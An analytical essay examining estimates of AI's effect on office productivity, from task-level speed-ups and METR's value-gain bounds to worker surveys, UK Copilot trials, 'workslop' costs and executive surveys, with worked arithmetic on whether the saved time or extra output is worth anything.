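The choice also carries an assumption about what people do with a faster tool. Suppose an office spends 10 of its 100 weekly hours on reports, and AI lets the staff write them five times as fast. If they write the same reports in 2 hours and spend the other 8 on equally valuable work, output rises by roughly 8%, in line with the 0.80. The logarithm describes an office that still spends 10 hours on reports and now writes five times as many. The formula then gives a gain of about 16%, which is right only if each extra report is worth, on average, about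 40% as much as an original one.

So the higher estimate depends on marginal value, which the sceptics on Hacker News doubted. Anthropic's revision shows how much. When the company assumed that workers cannot easily make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones (a teacher who plans lessons faster still has to teach them), the 1.8 points fell to between 0.7 and 0.9. After a further allowance for failed tasks, they fell to 0.8 for the website and 0.6 for business traffic.

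Anthropic has since published an interactive tool that lets users choose their own assumptions. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could...* (2026) reports that the outcomes range from a gentle boost to soaring GDP with high unemployment. They depend on how capable AI is, how fast it spreads, whether it supports or replaces workers, and whether people who lose their jobs find others. These factors do not include whether the work was worth doing.

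### The assumption that work is worth its wage

Both estimates use wages to measure how much each task matters to the economy. Acemoglu treated a 20% share of wages as a 20% share of GDP. Tamkin and McCrory priced a task by multiplying its hours by the hourly wage, and weighted it by its share of the national wage bill.

There is a good textbook reason to use wages as a measure of what office work is worth. Suppose an insurer can hire claims clerks for $60,000 a year. The first few clerks catch the most inflated claims and save it $150,000 each. Later ones check smaller claims and save $90,000, then $70,000. The insurer keeps hiring until one more clerk would save less than $60,000, so the last clerk hired saves about what the job pays. Losing any other clerk would cost the insurer about the same amount, because the remaining clerks would drop the least valuable claims and cover the rest.

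If every employer stops hiring when another hour of work would be worth less than its wage, each hour is worth its wage wherever the worker spends it. Employers would then never create useless jobs. The estimates are therefore based on the untested assumption that the sceptic's first premise, that much office work is worth little, is false.

The textbook argument depends on conditions that offices often don't meet. Tamkin and McCrory mention in a footnote that Hulten's theorem applies "in a competitive equilibrium without distortions", and Acemoglu's model assumes competitive markets throughout.

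The argument can fail when firms have market power, which usually makes wages understate the value of work. A firm with few rivals keeps its price up by producing less than customers would buy at a competitive price, so one more worker paid $60,000 might produce something worth $90,000 to customers. An employer that faces little competition for staff can also pay them less than they bring in. If AI speeds up work in firms like these and they expand, the gain could exceed the formula's estimate.

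When people work in a team, the value of each person's work is hard to measure. Suppose five people prepare a bid that wins a contract with a $500,000 profit. The firm can see that the team pays for itself, but it can't easily tell how much the person who formats the slides adds. It could overpay one member and underpay another for years without noticing.

Managers may also be spending other people's money. The head of a department with twelve staff may have more status, and often more pay, than the head of one with eight. If four of the twelve bring in $20,000 each and cost $60,000 each, the shareholders, not the manager, lose $160,000 a year. In a government department, taxpayers bear the loss. Graeber's flunkies, employed mainly to make someone else look or feel important, would be an example of such staff.

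Finally, an employee can be worth every dollar to the employer by taking business from rivals, as the writer of the polished bid did, while the economy gains little. (Acemoglu made a separate, very rough calculation for new AI tasks that do harm, such as online manipulation, and left it out of the 0.66%.)

An employer who meets all of these conditions still buys a person's time rather than individually priced tasks. An accountant paid $50 an hour costs the same for an hour spent on a tax return as for an hour spent on a memo that nobody opens. The job can be worth its salary because the returns are worth far more than $50 an hour. Hulten's theorem needs a value for each task, but the wage provides only an average for the whole job.

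For example, two analysts might each earn $50 an hour and spend five hours on a report. The first writes about prices, and the sales manager uses the report to decide what to charge. The second writes a summary that goes into a folder. AI cuts the time for each report to one hour. More pricing reports, on less important products, would be worth $80 each.

| | Pricing report | Unread summary |
|---|---|---|
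| Wage cost without AI | $250 | $250 |
| Wage cost with AI | $50 | $50 |
| Gain if 80% enters the formula directly, as in Acemoglu's approach | $200 | $200 |
| Gain with the logarithm, as in Tamkin and McCrory's | $402 | $402 |
| Actual gain if the analyst spends the four free hours on other work worth $50 an hour | $200 | $200 |
| Actual gain if the analyst writes four more of the same kind | $320 | $0 |

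Both formulas give the two reports the same value because neither takes their readers into account. This doesn't distort the result of Acemoglu's formula as long as the hours saved go to work that is worth the wage. But if the second analyst spends them writing more summaries, none of the recorded gain is real. The firm could also save the full $250 by dropping the summary, without buying any AI. Neither formula can include that saving, because both start by valuing the summary at $250.

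## Time saved, more output and more value

The sceptics' second premise, that a tool is worth only as much as the extra output it produces, leaves out what people could do with the hours it saves. It is easiest to see how much this leaves out by looking at a whole department.

The bank in the earlier example employs 300 people to write reports. Each writer costs $100,000 a year, so the department costs $30 million a year. At 2,000 working hours a year, an hour costs $50. If a report takes 20 hours, it costs $1,000, and the department writes 30,000 a year. Now an AI tool makes the writers three times as fast, so a report takes 6 hours and 40 minutes and costs $333. For simplicity, this assumes the tool is free.

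### Four uses of a faster tool

If the bank wants no more than 30,000 reports, 200 of the writers can move to other work. If that work is worth what they cost, the bank gains $20 million a year, whatever the reports are worth.

The gain can also be smaller, and it is zero if the 200 move to another department whose reports nobody reads. If the bank dismisses them, it saves $20 million in wages, but the country gains nothing until they find other jobs. If that takes six months, the country's gain in the first year is at most $10 million.

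Suppose instead that all 300 people carry on writing and the bank gets 90,000 reports. Its wage bill hasn't changed, so its gain is whatever the 60,000 extra reports are worth. If nobody opens them, they are worth nothing. If six people spend ten minutes each reading every extra report, that takes an hour of staff time per report, or $50, which comes to $3 million a year. The bank then loses money unless the extra reports improve somebody's decisions by more than that. If each extra report were worth $500 after the readers' time, the bank would gain $30 million, which is more than it could get by moving 200 people to other work. Keeping them on reports is the better choice only if each extra report is worth more than $333 after the readers' time, because that is what the writers' time would bring in elsewhere.

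The staff may also keep the time for themselves. They hand in the same 30,000 reports, tell nobody, and have about 1,330 free hours a year each. The bank's sales and costs don't move, but the staff are better off. If a free hour at work is worth $15 to them, the gain is about $20,000 per person and $6 million altogether. (An hour at home would be worth more to them than an hour at a desk spent looking busy.)

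Finally, the bank might notice that nobody reads the reports and stop writing them. That frees all 300 people, saves $30 million a year and needs no AI. It is $10 million better than using AI to move 200 people, because the bank would still be paying the other 100 to write the reports.

So the second premise is true of extra output but not of freed time. To reach their conclusion, the sceptics also need to claim that offices will mostly use the tool to produce more, or will waste the time it frees.

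The $20 million saving also depends on what the bank would have done without the tool. If it would have gone on paying 300 people for years, the saving can be credited to the tool. If it was about to abolish the reports, the tool is worth nothing and might even do harm, because a bank looking for savings is more likely to overlook a $10 million department than a $30 million one. If the department survives because of its lower cost, the bank wastes $10 million a year that it would otherwise have kept. Comparing the accounts before and after AI arrived would not distinguish these cases, since the department's costs fall by $20 million in each.

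### From speed-up to value gain

Most office workers do several kinds of work, and a tool speeds up some of them more than others. People respond by doing more of what has become quick, which makes it hard to work out how much more their day is worth. Two economists at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and how much they speed people up, found a way to limit the range of possible answers. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, compare two speed-ups with the value gain, which is how much more a worker's output is worth for the same hours:

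speed-up on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed-up on new tasks

"Old tasks" are the tasks a person did in a typical day before AI. Their speed-up is the time they took without AI divided by the time they would take with it. "New tasks" are the tasks the person does now that AI is available, including any that don't use it. Their speed-up is the time they would take without AI divided by the time they take now.

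Suppose an account manager works eight hours a day, and a report and a client call each take an hour. Before AI, the manager writes four reports and makes four calls. AI then cuts the time for a report to 20 minutes but doesn't shorten the calls. The manager still spends half the day on each, so writes 12 reports and makes four calls.

With AI, the old day's eight hours of work would take 5 hours 20 minutes (four hours of calls and 1 hour 20 minutes of writing), so the speed-up on old tasks is 1.5. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 16 without it (12 hours of writing and four of calls), so the speed-up on new tasks is 2.

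The value gain is at least 1.5 if one and a half times as much of everything is worth one and a half times as much. With AI, the manager could have spent two hours writing six reports and six hours on six calls, one and a half times as much of each as before. The manager chose 12 reports and four calls instead, presumably because that day's work is worth at least as much.

The new day is worth at most twice the old one. Before AI, the manager could have written six reports and made two calls in eight hours, which is exactly half of the new day's work and so worth half as much. The manager chose four reports and four calls instead, so the old day was worth at least half of the new one.

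The value gain is between 1.5 and 2, depending on how well extra reports make up for calls that the manager doesn't make. METR's shorter companion note uses an illustrative formula in which a day's value is the square root of the product of the two task counts. Under this formula, a day of only reports is worth nothing. The old day is worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new one √(12 × 4) = 6.93, so the value gain is 1.73.

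METR's examples are about a software engineer who splits the day between documents and code, but the arithmetic is the same. They correspond to the rows for speed-ups of 2 and 5 below.

| Speed-up on reports alone | Speed-up on old tasks | Value gain (by METR's formula) | Speed-up on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 4.47 | 10.50 |

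The limits become less informative as the tool gets faster. If the tool sped up reports by a factor of 20, the manager could truthfully claim to get through today's tasks more than ten times as fast, but the day might be worth only twice what it was.

The reasoning is about a century old and comes from the study of the cost of living. A worker has a limited number of hours, and AI reduces the hours some tasks take, much as a discount reduces the price of some goods. To measure what a discount is worth to shoppers, a statistician can add up the saving on the goods they used to buy or on the goods they buy now. The first figure is too small because it ignores shoppers' switch to the discounted goods. The second is too large because shoppers would not have bought as much of those goods at full price. The economist A. A. Konüs worked out in 1924 that the true change in the cost of living lies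 between the two.

### Work nobody would have done by hand

The two speed-ups differ most for tasks that people do only because AI has made them faster. Cunningham and Whitfill call these *Cadillac tasks*. The name seems to come from an earlier draft, *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham 2026), which compared AI to a discount that brings a Cadillac down to the price of a Toyota. Someone who would otherwise have bought the Toyota gets a nicer car, but has not saved the full price of a Cadillac.

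One of the two economists began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Building an app by hand would have taken months. The speed-up is enormous, but he had built almost no apps before, which suggests he never thought they were worth much effort.

In an example from Cunningham's draft, Cunningham spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT review the research on some question, which would take eight hours by hand. Cunningham now seems to do 16 hours' work in an eight-hour day, and the speed-up is just under 2 when measured on the new set of tasks. But if Cunningham never wrote such reviews before, the speed-up on the old set is exactly 1. The behaviour shows only that a review is worth more than five minutes of Cunningham's other work and less than eight hours of it.

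The draft also imagines a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who earns $50,000 and buys no gold seems to gain nothing, measured by the goods they bought before the price fell. Suppose they now spend $500 a year on gold taps and spoons, which would have cost $50,000 at the old price. Measured by the goods they buy now, their income has roughly doubled, but the real gain is having gold taps instead of steel ones.

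The bank's 60,000 extra reports are Cadillac tasks if the bank didn't think they were worth $1,000 each. It could have hired more people to write them but never did.

Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common and partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national productivity figures grow slowly. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, says this may be a more convincing explanation than delay or measurement errors. But Cadillac tasks can explain much of the gap only if people do many of them, and nobody has counted them across the economy.

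METR also applied the idea to Tamkin and McCrory's forecast that AI would raise US labour productivity by 1.8% a year. METR suspects the forecast is too high, even though it weights tasks by how people spent their time before AI, which should, if anything, make it too low. The 80% time saving on the requests people bring to Claude may not hold for other work in the same category. An office assistant might write a memo from supplied notes in a fifth of the time, and so write more memos of that sort, while a memo that requires calls to six colleagues takes as long as before. Windfall Trust is not persuaded, because chatbots can translate or write a text from start to finish, and the categories are already narrow. That seems right for translation, but for many memos, finding out what to put in them takes longer than the writing.

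### If the extra work is worth less

The limits on the value gain rest on the assumption that one and a half times as much of every kind of work is worth one and a half times as much. Sceptics would dispute this, because it means that more work never brings diminishing returns as long as every kind of work grows together. The bank's writers do only one kind of work, and their speed-up is 3 on old and new tasks alike, so the inequality would put the value gain at exactly 3. That figure depends on the third report on a subject being worth as much as the first.

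According to Windfall Trust, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord criticised the METR economists' assumptions about utility functions, the formulas that convert a mix of tasks into a value. The economists accepted that they had simplified but replied that their main point holds under broader assumptions.

The criticism affects the estimated gain in value. Suppose the account manager's work has diminishing returns, so that four times as many reports and calls are worth only twice as much. The manager would still choose 12 reports and four calls, but the value gain would be 1.32 rather than 1.73, which is below the supposed minimum of 1.5. The reply is right if the gain is measured in time instead. Without AI, the manager would need 1.73 times as many hours to match the value of a day's work with AI, whether or not returns diminish.

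*Formal Uplift* also has a version that does without the assumption. It uses amounts gained rather than ratios, and supposes that spare hours always have some other use of constant value. For the bank, that use is other work at $50 an hour. AI saves $667 on each report, so:

$667 × 30,000 old reports = $20 million ≤ gain ≤ $667 × 90,000 new reports = $60 million

The gain is at least $20 million because the bank can still produce only 30,000 reports and move the 200 people to other work. It is at most $60 million because the bank turned down the extra reports when they cost $1,000 each, so none can be worth more than that. Hulten's theorem, in the logarithmic form that Tamkin and McCrory used, gives $33 million.

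If nobody reads the extra reports, however, the bank gains nothing, which is well below the minimum. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the bank puts its people to the best use available. METR grants the general point in a footnote. People choose tasks by how much time they think AI saves, which may be wrong, and they sometimes use a new tool to learn it rather than because it helps today. Both habits could even make the speed-up on new tasks smaller than the speed-up on old ones. METR and the sceptics on Hacker News still disagree about whether the people who decide how an office spends its time decide well. A department head spends the shareholders' money, so unlike someone who builds apps on a Saturday, they don't bear the full loss from a bad choice.

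An estimate for AI researchers shows how much follows from assuming that people make sensible choices. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, estimated that if researchers spent half their time on code before AI and still do, the value of their work rose by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83.

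That estimate barely changes if researchers have shifted their time. If code became 23 times as quick to write but extra code added little value, they would spend only 17% of their time on it. If it became 4.2 times as quick to write and stayed very useful, they would spend 95% of their time on it. Researchers write eight times as much code in both cases, and the value gain is 2.75 in the first and 3.07 in the second. If code had become both extremely quick to write and extremely useful, they would have written far more than eight times as much.

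Kwa then allowed for differences between kinds of code and settled on about 2.5. Others at METR disagree. One worry is that AI writes longer code to do the same thing, and another is that some of the code is perhaps only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. Kwa mentions a METR project in which somebody redid the entire statistical method for one check.

If people choose their work sensibly, even a barely useful task is worth at least the time they spend on it. Suppose a task would take 25 hours by hand and takes one hour with AI. Anyone who gives up an hour of ordinary work to do it must think it is worth at least that hour, or 4% of the value of 25 hours of ordinary work. Kwa concedes that coding with AI is fun and that people may do more of it than is useful. In that case the minimum no longer applies, and it doesn't apply to a report that an employee writes because the boss expects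 one.

Cunningham's draft suggests finding out how much people value such tasks by making them slightly inconvenient. A company could require five minutes of tedious puzzles before each use of AI and see which uses stop. Those uses were worth less to people than the time they already took plus five minutes. An office could test reports the same way by having whoever requests one fill in a short form first.

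### What workers say about speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported a threefold speed-up from AI. METR also asked respondents three questions about value, such as how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, or how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire. The median answers on value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

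The difference is in the direction the inequality predicts, if respondents had their current tasks in mind when they answered about speed. METR had expected a larger difference. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speed-up for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, although the website may hardly matter to the academic's research.

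Both figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents claimed a value gain of at least ten times on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know about its earlier finding that developers overestimated how much AI sped them up, gave the lowest answers of any group.

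METR's results also call for caution as a measure of what office work is worth, because METR defined value as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. A report writer at the bank whose boss is delighted to have three times as many reports could truthfully answer "three times", even if nobody else ever opened them.

Records of AI use have a similar limitation. METR (2026) used an AI model to assess 5,305 records of work that seven METR technical staff did with Claude Code, a coding tool, and estimated that AI sped up the tasks by a factor of between 1.5 and 13. But the figures cover only tasks where the staff used AI, and they chose those tasks knowing the tool was available. The figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the gain in value than to an estimate of it.

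Giving everyone the same task keeps the mix of tasks from changing. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the effect of a better tool more cleanly, but because the researchers picked the task, it cannot show whether people would spend the saved time on anything as useful.

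### When everyone can produce it cheaply

So far the bank's reports have had no price. Suppose instead that a research firm, also with 300 staff, writes 30,000 reports a year and sells them for $1,000 each. Its sales of $30 million just cover its wages. If every research firm buys the same AI tool, each can write a report for $333, and competition will push the price down towards that.

The firm's *revenue productivity* is its sales per unit of input, here per worker. It can move quite differently from the number of reports each worker writes:

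| | Before AI | Only this firm has AI | All firms have AI, and customers buy three times as many reports | All firms have AI, and customers buy no more reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a report | $1,000 | $1,000 | $333 | $333 |
| Reports sold | 30,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Staff | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Reports per worker | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Sales | $30 million | $90 million | $30 million | $10 million |
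| Sales per worker | $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

If only one firm has the tool, it can take customers from its rivals without cutting its price much, and its sales per worker triple. Once the rivals have the tool too, sales per worker return to $100,000, so an economist who saw only the firm's accounts would conclude that AI had no effect. The tax preparer's hourly revenue stayed at $200 in the same way.

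The gain has gone to the customers. If they buy the same 30,000 reports, they pay $10 million instead of $30 million and have $20 million to spend on something else. If they buy 90,000, they save the same $20 million on the first 30,000 and also get 60,000 more reports, which cost $333 each and are worth between $333 and $1,000 each to them. Their total gain is then between $20 million and $60 million, the same range as for the bank, and for the same reason.

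When customers don't buy more reports, 200 writers also have to find other work, and the economy's gain depends on where they go. A St. Louis Fed speech on monetary policy, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, notes that when one sector becomes more productive and its prices fall, workers and money typically move to complementary sectors that may be less productive. If each former writer produces only $70,000 a year in the next job, the economy gains $14 million a year rather than $20 million.

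When the price of a report falls from $1,000 to $333, customers keep buying until one more is worth only $333 to them, but the reports they would have bought at $1,000 are worth as much as before. The case is different if the price falls because people want the product less. A company that paid for an elaborate animation because few others could afford one loses something when everybody has one, and cheaper production does not make up for that loss.

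The Fortune article doesn't make this distinction. It quotes Ozkan, the St. Louis Fed economist, as saying that what AI makes abundant will probably become less valuable. Lichtenberg went further and wrote that falling prices may already be cancelling out AI's gains in the statistics. Ozkan's quoted remark is a prediction and doesn't mention the statistics.

Ozkan, Kalyani and Sullivan published their own account of the research on the same day, in the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), and it does not mention falling prices either. It reports that total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and machines, grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and offers delay as the explanation. The research could not have tested whether falling prices were the cause, because it sorted sentences from earnings calls by topic, tone and tense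 and had no data on what customers paid.

The idea may still be correct, and it could explain some puzzling survey results. Fortune (2026) reported that the Atlanta Fed surveyed about 750 executives and found that they perceived larger productivity gains than researchers could measure from indicators such as revenue. The Atlanta Fed attributed this gap to delay. The same gap would appear if prices fell, because staff would do more work while revenue stayed flat, or if nobody wanted the extra work.

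Customers' bills could help distinguish these explanations. If customers are benefiting from AI, they should be paying less for the same legal advice, market research or design work, or getting more for the same money. If prices and sales are both unchanged, the extra work has probably not reached customers.

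## What studies find between the faster worker and the firm's accounts

Researchers rarely see customers' bills. Instead, they time people at a task, ask workers about their week or ask executives about their firm. The gains they find are usually largest for single tasks and smallest for whole firms.

### From graded essays to sales

The 40% and 14% in Acemoglu's forecast come from two early experiments. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases, and chose at random who could use ChatGPT. Graders who did not know which texts came from ChatGPT users rated those texts 0.4 standard deviations higher, which would put an average text above about 65% of those written without the tool.

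Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents while a large software company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% to 15% more problems an hour, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, economist Alex Imas's running review of such studies. The least experienced gained 30% to 35%, while the most skilled gained almost nothing and sometimes did slightly worse work.

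Graded essays and resolved chats have no price. A grader can recognise a good press release without knowing whether any newspaper will use it. A resolved chat is closer to something the company needs, but faster agents don't increase the number of customers with problems. The gain is therefore the wages the company saves, or the value of the other work agents do in the time this frees.

A few experiments have measured sales, revenue or profit. Fang and colleagues ran seven field experiments in online retail in 2023 and 2024, and found that customer service chatbots raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions by about 2%. Otis and colleagues gave an AI adviser to some of 640 Kenyan small business owners for five months, and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, but those who had been struggling lost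 8% to 10%. Most office writing is more like the advice than the product descriptions, because it doesn't go straight to a shopper and its value depends on what the reader does with it.

### What workers do with the time

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh (2026) tried to measure whether the time workers saved with AI led to more output. They surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list and estimated how many hours a week AI had saved or added on each. They also rated their current output, with their output before AI set at 100. Someone who used to write 10 reports a month and now writes 12 would answer 120.

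About 37% of the workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and it had saved them an average of 3.8% of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half of these users had saved hardly any time, while a few had saved more than 20%. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4%. Bick, Blandin and Deming found the same overall saving in the United States.

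Time saved had almost no relationship with change in output (a correlation of 0.008). Suh and Oh concluded that workers had mostly taken the saved time as leisure on the job. They attribute this to the fixed targets many employers set, which give a clerk who finishes early little reason to do more. Workers who had saved time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output had not changed.

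The correlation is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks. Suppose AI makes two clerks about 10% faster. One does the same work in less time and reports a time saving of 10% and an output of 100. The other works the same hours and reports no time saving and an output of 110. Both have gained equally, but the clerk who saved time has produced less. If a sample combines such pairs with workers who saved time and also produced more because AI helped them a lot, the correlation can be near zero even though average output has risen. Rough guesses also weaken the correlation, because few people know their own output to within 10%.

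Suh and Oh also estimated leisure directly, as the share of time at work that people spend not working. Among users it rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. That is a third of the hour and a half they saved, so they must have spent most of the saved time on something other than leisure.

Danish workers say they spend the time they save with AI on other work. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, with the help of Statistics Denmark. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, from accountants to teachers. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, about 30% did more of the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some gave more than one answer. The Danish results may differ from the Korean ones partly because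 the surveys asked different questions. Suh and Oh asked people for their total hours and their actual working hours, whereas Danes who took longer breaks had to admit it in a survey from the national statistics office.

Humlum and Vestergaard then matched the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared how pay had changed for chatbot users and similar non-users since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If both groups' pay rose by 6%, the estimated effect is zero, even if the users earned more to begin with. The estimates for pay and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. The same was true for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains. Humlum and Vestergaard write in their summary of the study that 98% of users say chatbots have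 had no effect on their earnings.

Flat pay does not show that the saved time was worthless. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%, and Fortune (2025) reported that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains had reached workers' pay. At those rates, pay would rise by at most 0.03 × 0.07, or about 0.2%. The later version could rule out only effects at least ten times as large, so it would have found flat pay whether workers spent the time on valuable work, useless work or breaks. Sales would be a better test, but the researchers had firms' financial data only up to 2022.

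Some of the freed time goes to work that AI has created. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% elsewhere. Around 35% of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work due to AI, mostly because their pupils used it. Detecting AI-written homework takes teachers' time, but at best it returns the school to where it was before chatbots.

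### Copilot in the British civil service

British government departments have published several evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Excel. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 staff in late 2024. Staff reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, over 5% of an eight-hour day, but the trial had no comparison group.

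The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 staff who had Copilot with 2,535 who didn't, and estimated that the tool saved 19 minutes a day. This seems to be an average per task over eight routine tasks, because the savings on searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25 minutes) were each larger. Someone who did all eight would then save about two and a half hours a day, which is hard to reconcile with only 30% of users saying they saved more than one hour. Many of the users had volunteered for a licence, so they may already have been quicker than their colleagues.

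In that trial, 89% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, much like the Danes. Their employer was asking, so they had good reason not to report taking longer breaks.

The smallest trial is the most useful for judging value. For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 staff kept a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If either answer was no, the analysts subtracted the time spent instead of adding the time saved. For example, an image that took half an hour with Copilot and would have taken two hours by hand first counts as a saving of 1.5 hours, but counts as a loss of half an hour if nobody used it.

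| Task | Average hours saved, before adjustment | After adjusting for unused output | After also adjusting for tasks done only because of Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Most of the drop in savings on data analysis and editing comes from tasks that people did only because they had Copilot, which METR's economists call Cadillac tasks. These tasks are probably not a pure loss, since people who choose to spend half an hour on something usually think it is worth half an hour. But these staff were trying out a new tool, so some of the tasks may have been practice. The saving on drafting barely changed, because staff used the drafts and would have written the documents anyway,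 though that does not establish that anyone read them.

The department's analysts also watched six staff work with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarised reports better, and in about 13 minutes instead of 42. But they took longer to analyse data in Excel (25 minutes against 21) and made more mistakes, although the diaries had recorded large time savings on data analysis. The groups are far too small for firm conclusions, but METR found a similar mismatch when 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks with and without AI tools. As Imas recounts, the programmers were 19% slower with the tools but believed afterwards that they had been 20% faster. Both tests used tools that are now out of date, but people may be no better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

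Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in the productivity of those who had it. The department found no robust evidence of one either, though it had collected little data on the question.

### Work passed to colleagues

A diary also misses the time that colleagues lose when they have to make sense of a poor AI draft.

Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, introduced the term *workslop* in the Harvard Business Review in September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* defines it as AI-generated content that "looks good, but lacks substance". The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online, and 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. Each incident took about two hours to deal with. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that 40% of workslop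 came from colleagues at the same level, 18% was sent to managers by their staff, and 16% was sent to staff by their managers.

From the hours, the researchers worked out a cost of $186 a month per employee, and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The second figure follows from the first only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop:

10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 months ≈ $8.9 million

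Alex Liebscher, one of BetterUp's own researchers, told AB magazine, an accountancy journal, that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than the same work would have taken if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, AI accounts for about a sixth of the estimated cost, or roughly $1.5 million a year instead of $9 million. The estimate also leaves out any time the senders saved. If a sender saved 30 minutes and each recipient lost 20, the company would gain ten minutes with one recipient and lose ten with two.

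The survey's figures are also hard to reconcile. If a desk worker's time costs $50 an hour, $186 a month covers just under two incidents. But respondents also estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop. Two incidents would be 15.4% of about 13 items, and most desk workers get more emails than that in a morning. Respondents may have counted only the worst cases they remembered. They also had to guess which bad documents came from AI, and could easily have blamed AI for a colleague's carelessness.

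The survey is decent evidence that the problem is common but poor evidence of its cost. BetterUp's infographic on the survey ends with an advertisement for its own platform. A company could get a better estimate by timing everyone who handles a document, from the first draft to the decision it was meant to inform.

### What executives see

NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) summarizes a survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%. Another version of Yotzov and colleagues' abstract gives the share reporting no effect only as more than 80%. Three central banks and an Australian university put identical questions to firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms already used AI, but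 the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a separate group of American employees averaged 1.8 hours.

These answers conflict less with workers' reports than the headlines suggest. If AI saves 1.4% of working time across the whole workforce, as it did in Korea, and staff turn half of that into useful work, the firm gains 0.7%. Few executives could detect a gain that small, because sales rise and fall by more than that for other reasons, so "no effect" would be an honest answer.

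Finance chiefs gave more detailed answers in the Atlanta Fed's survey of about 750 executives, which Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, describe in full. The researchers put their questions, mostly to American firms, at the end of 2025 and measured productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment, and subtracted:

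implied gain = growth in revenue due to AI − growth in employment due to AI

The respondents chose ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each range. Suppose a finance chief answers that AI raised output per worker by 5.1% to 10%, raised revenue by 1% to 5% and left employment unchanged. The reported gain is 7.5%, the implied gain is 3% (the 3% rise in revenue minus the 0% change in employment), and the gap is 4.5 points.

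The average reported gain for 2025 was 1.8%, and the average implied gain was 0.6%. For 2026 the executives expected 3.0% and 1.8%, respectively. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the calculation with the lowest and highest values in each range. In 2025 the median firm had no gain on either measure, which fits what Yotzov and colleagues found.

The implied gain, which the researchers call measured productivity, relies on a revenue figure supplied by the same executive, not on the firms' accounts. The executive had to guess what revenue would have been without AI. So the gap is between two opinions held by one person, who thinks that staff are producing more because of AI and that most of the extra has not reached sales.

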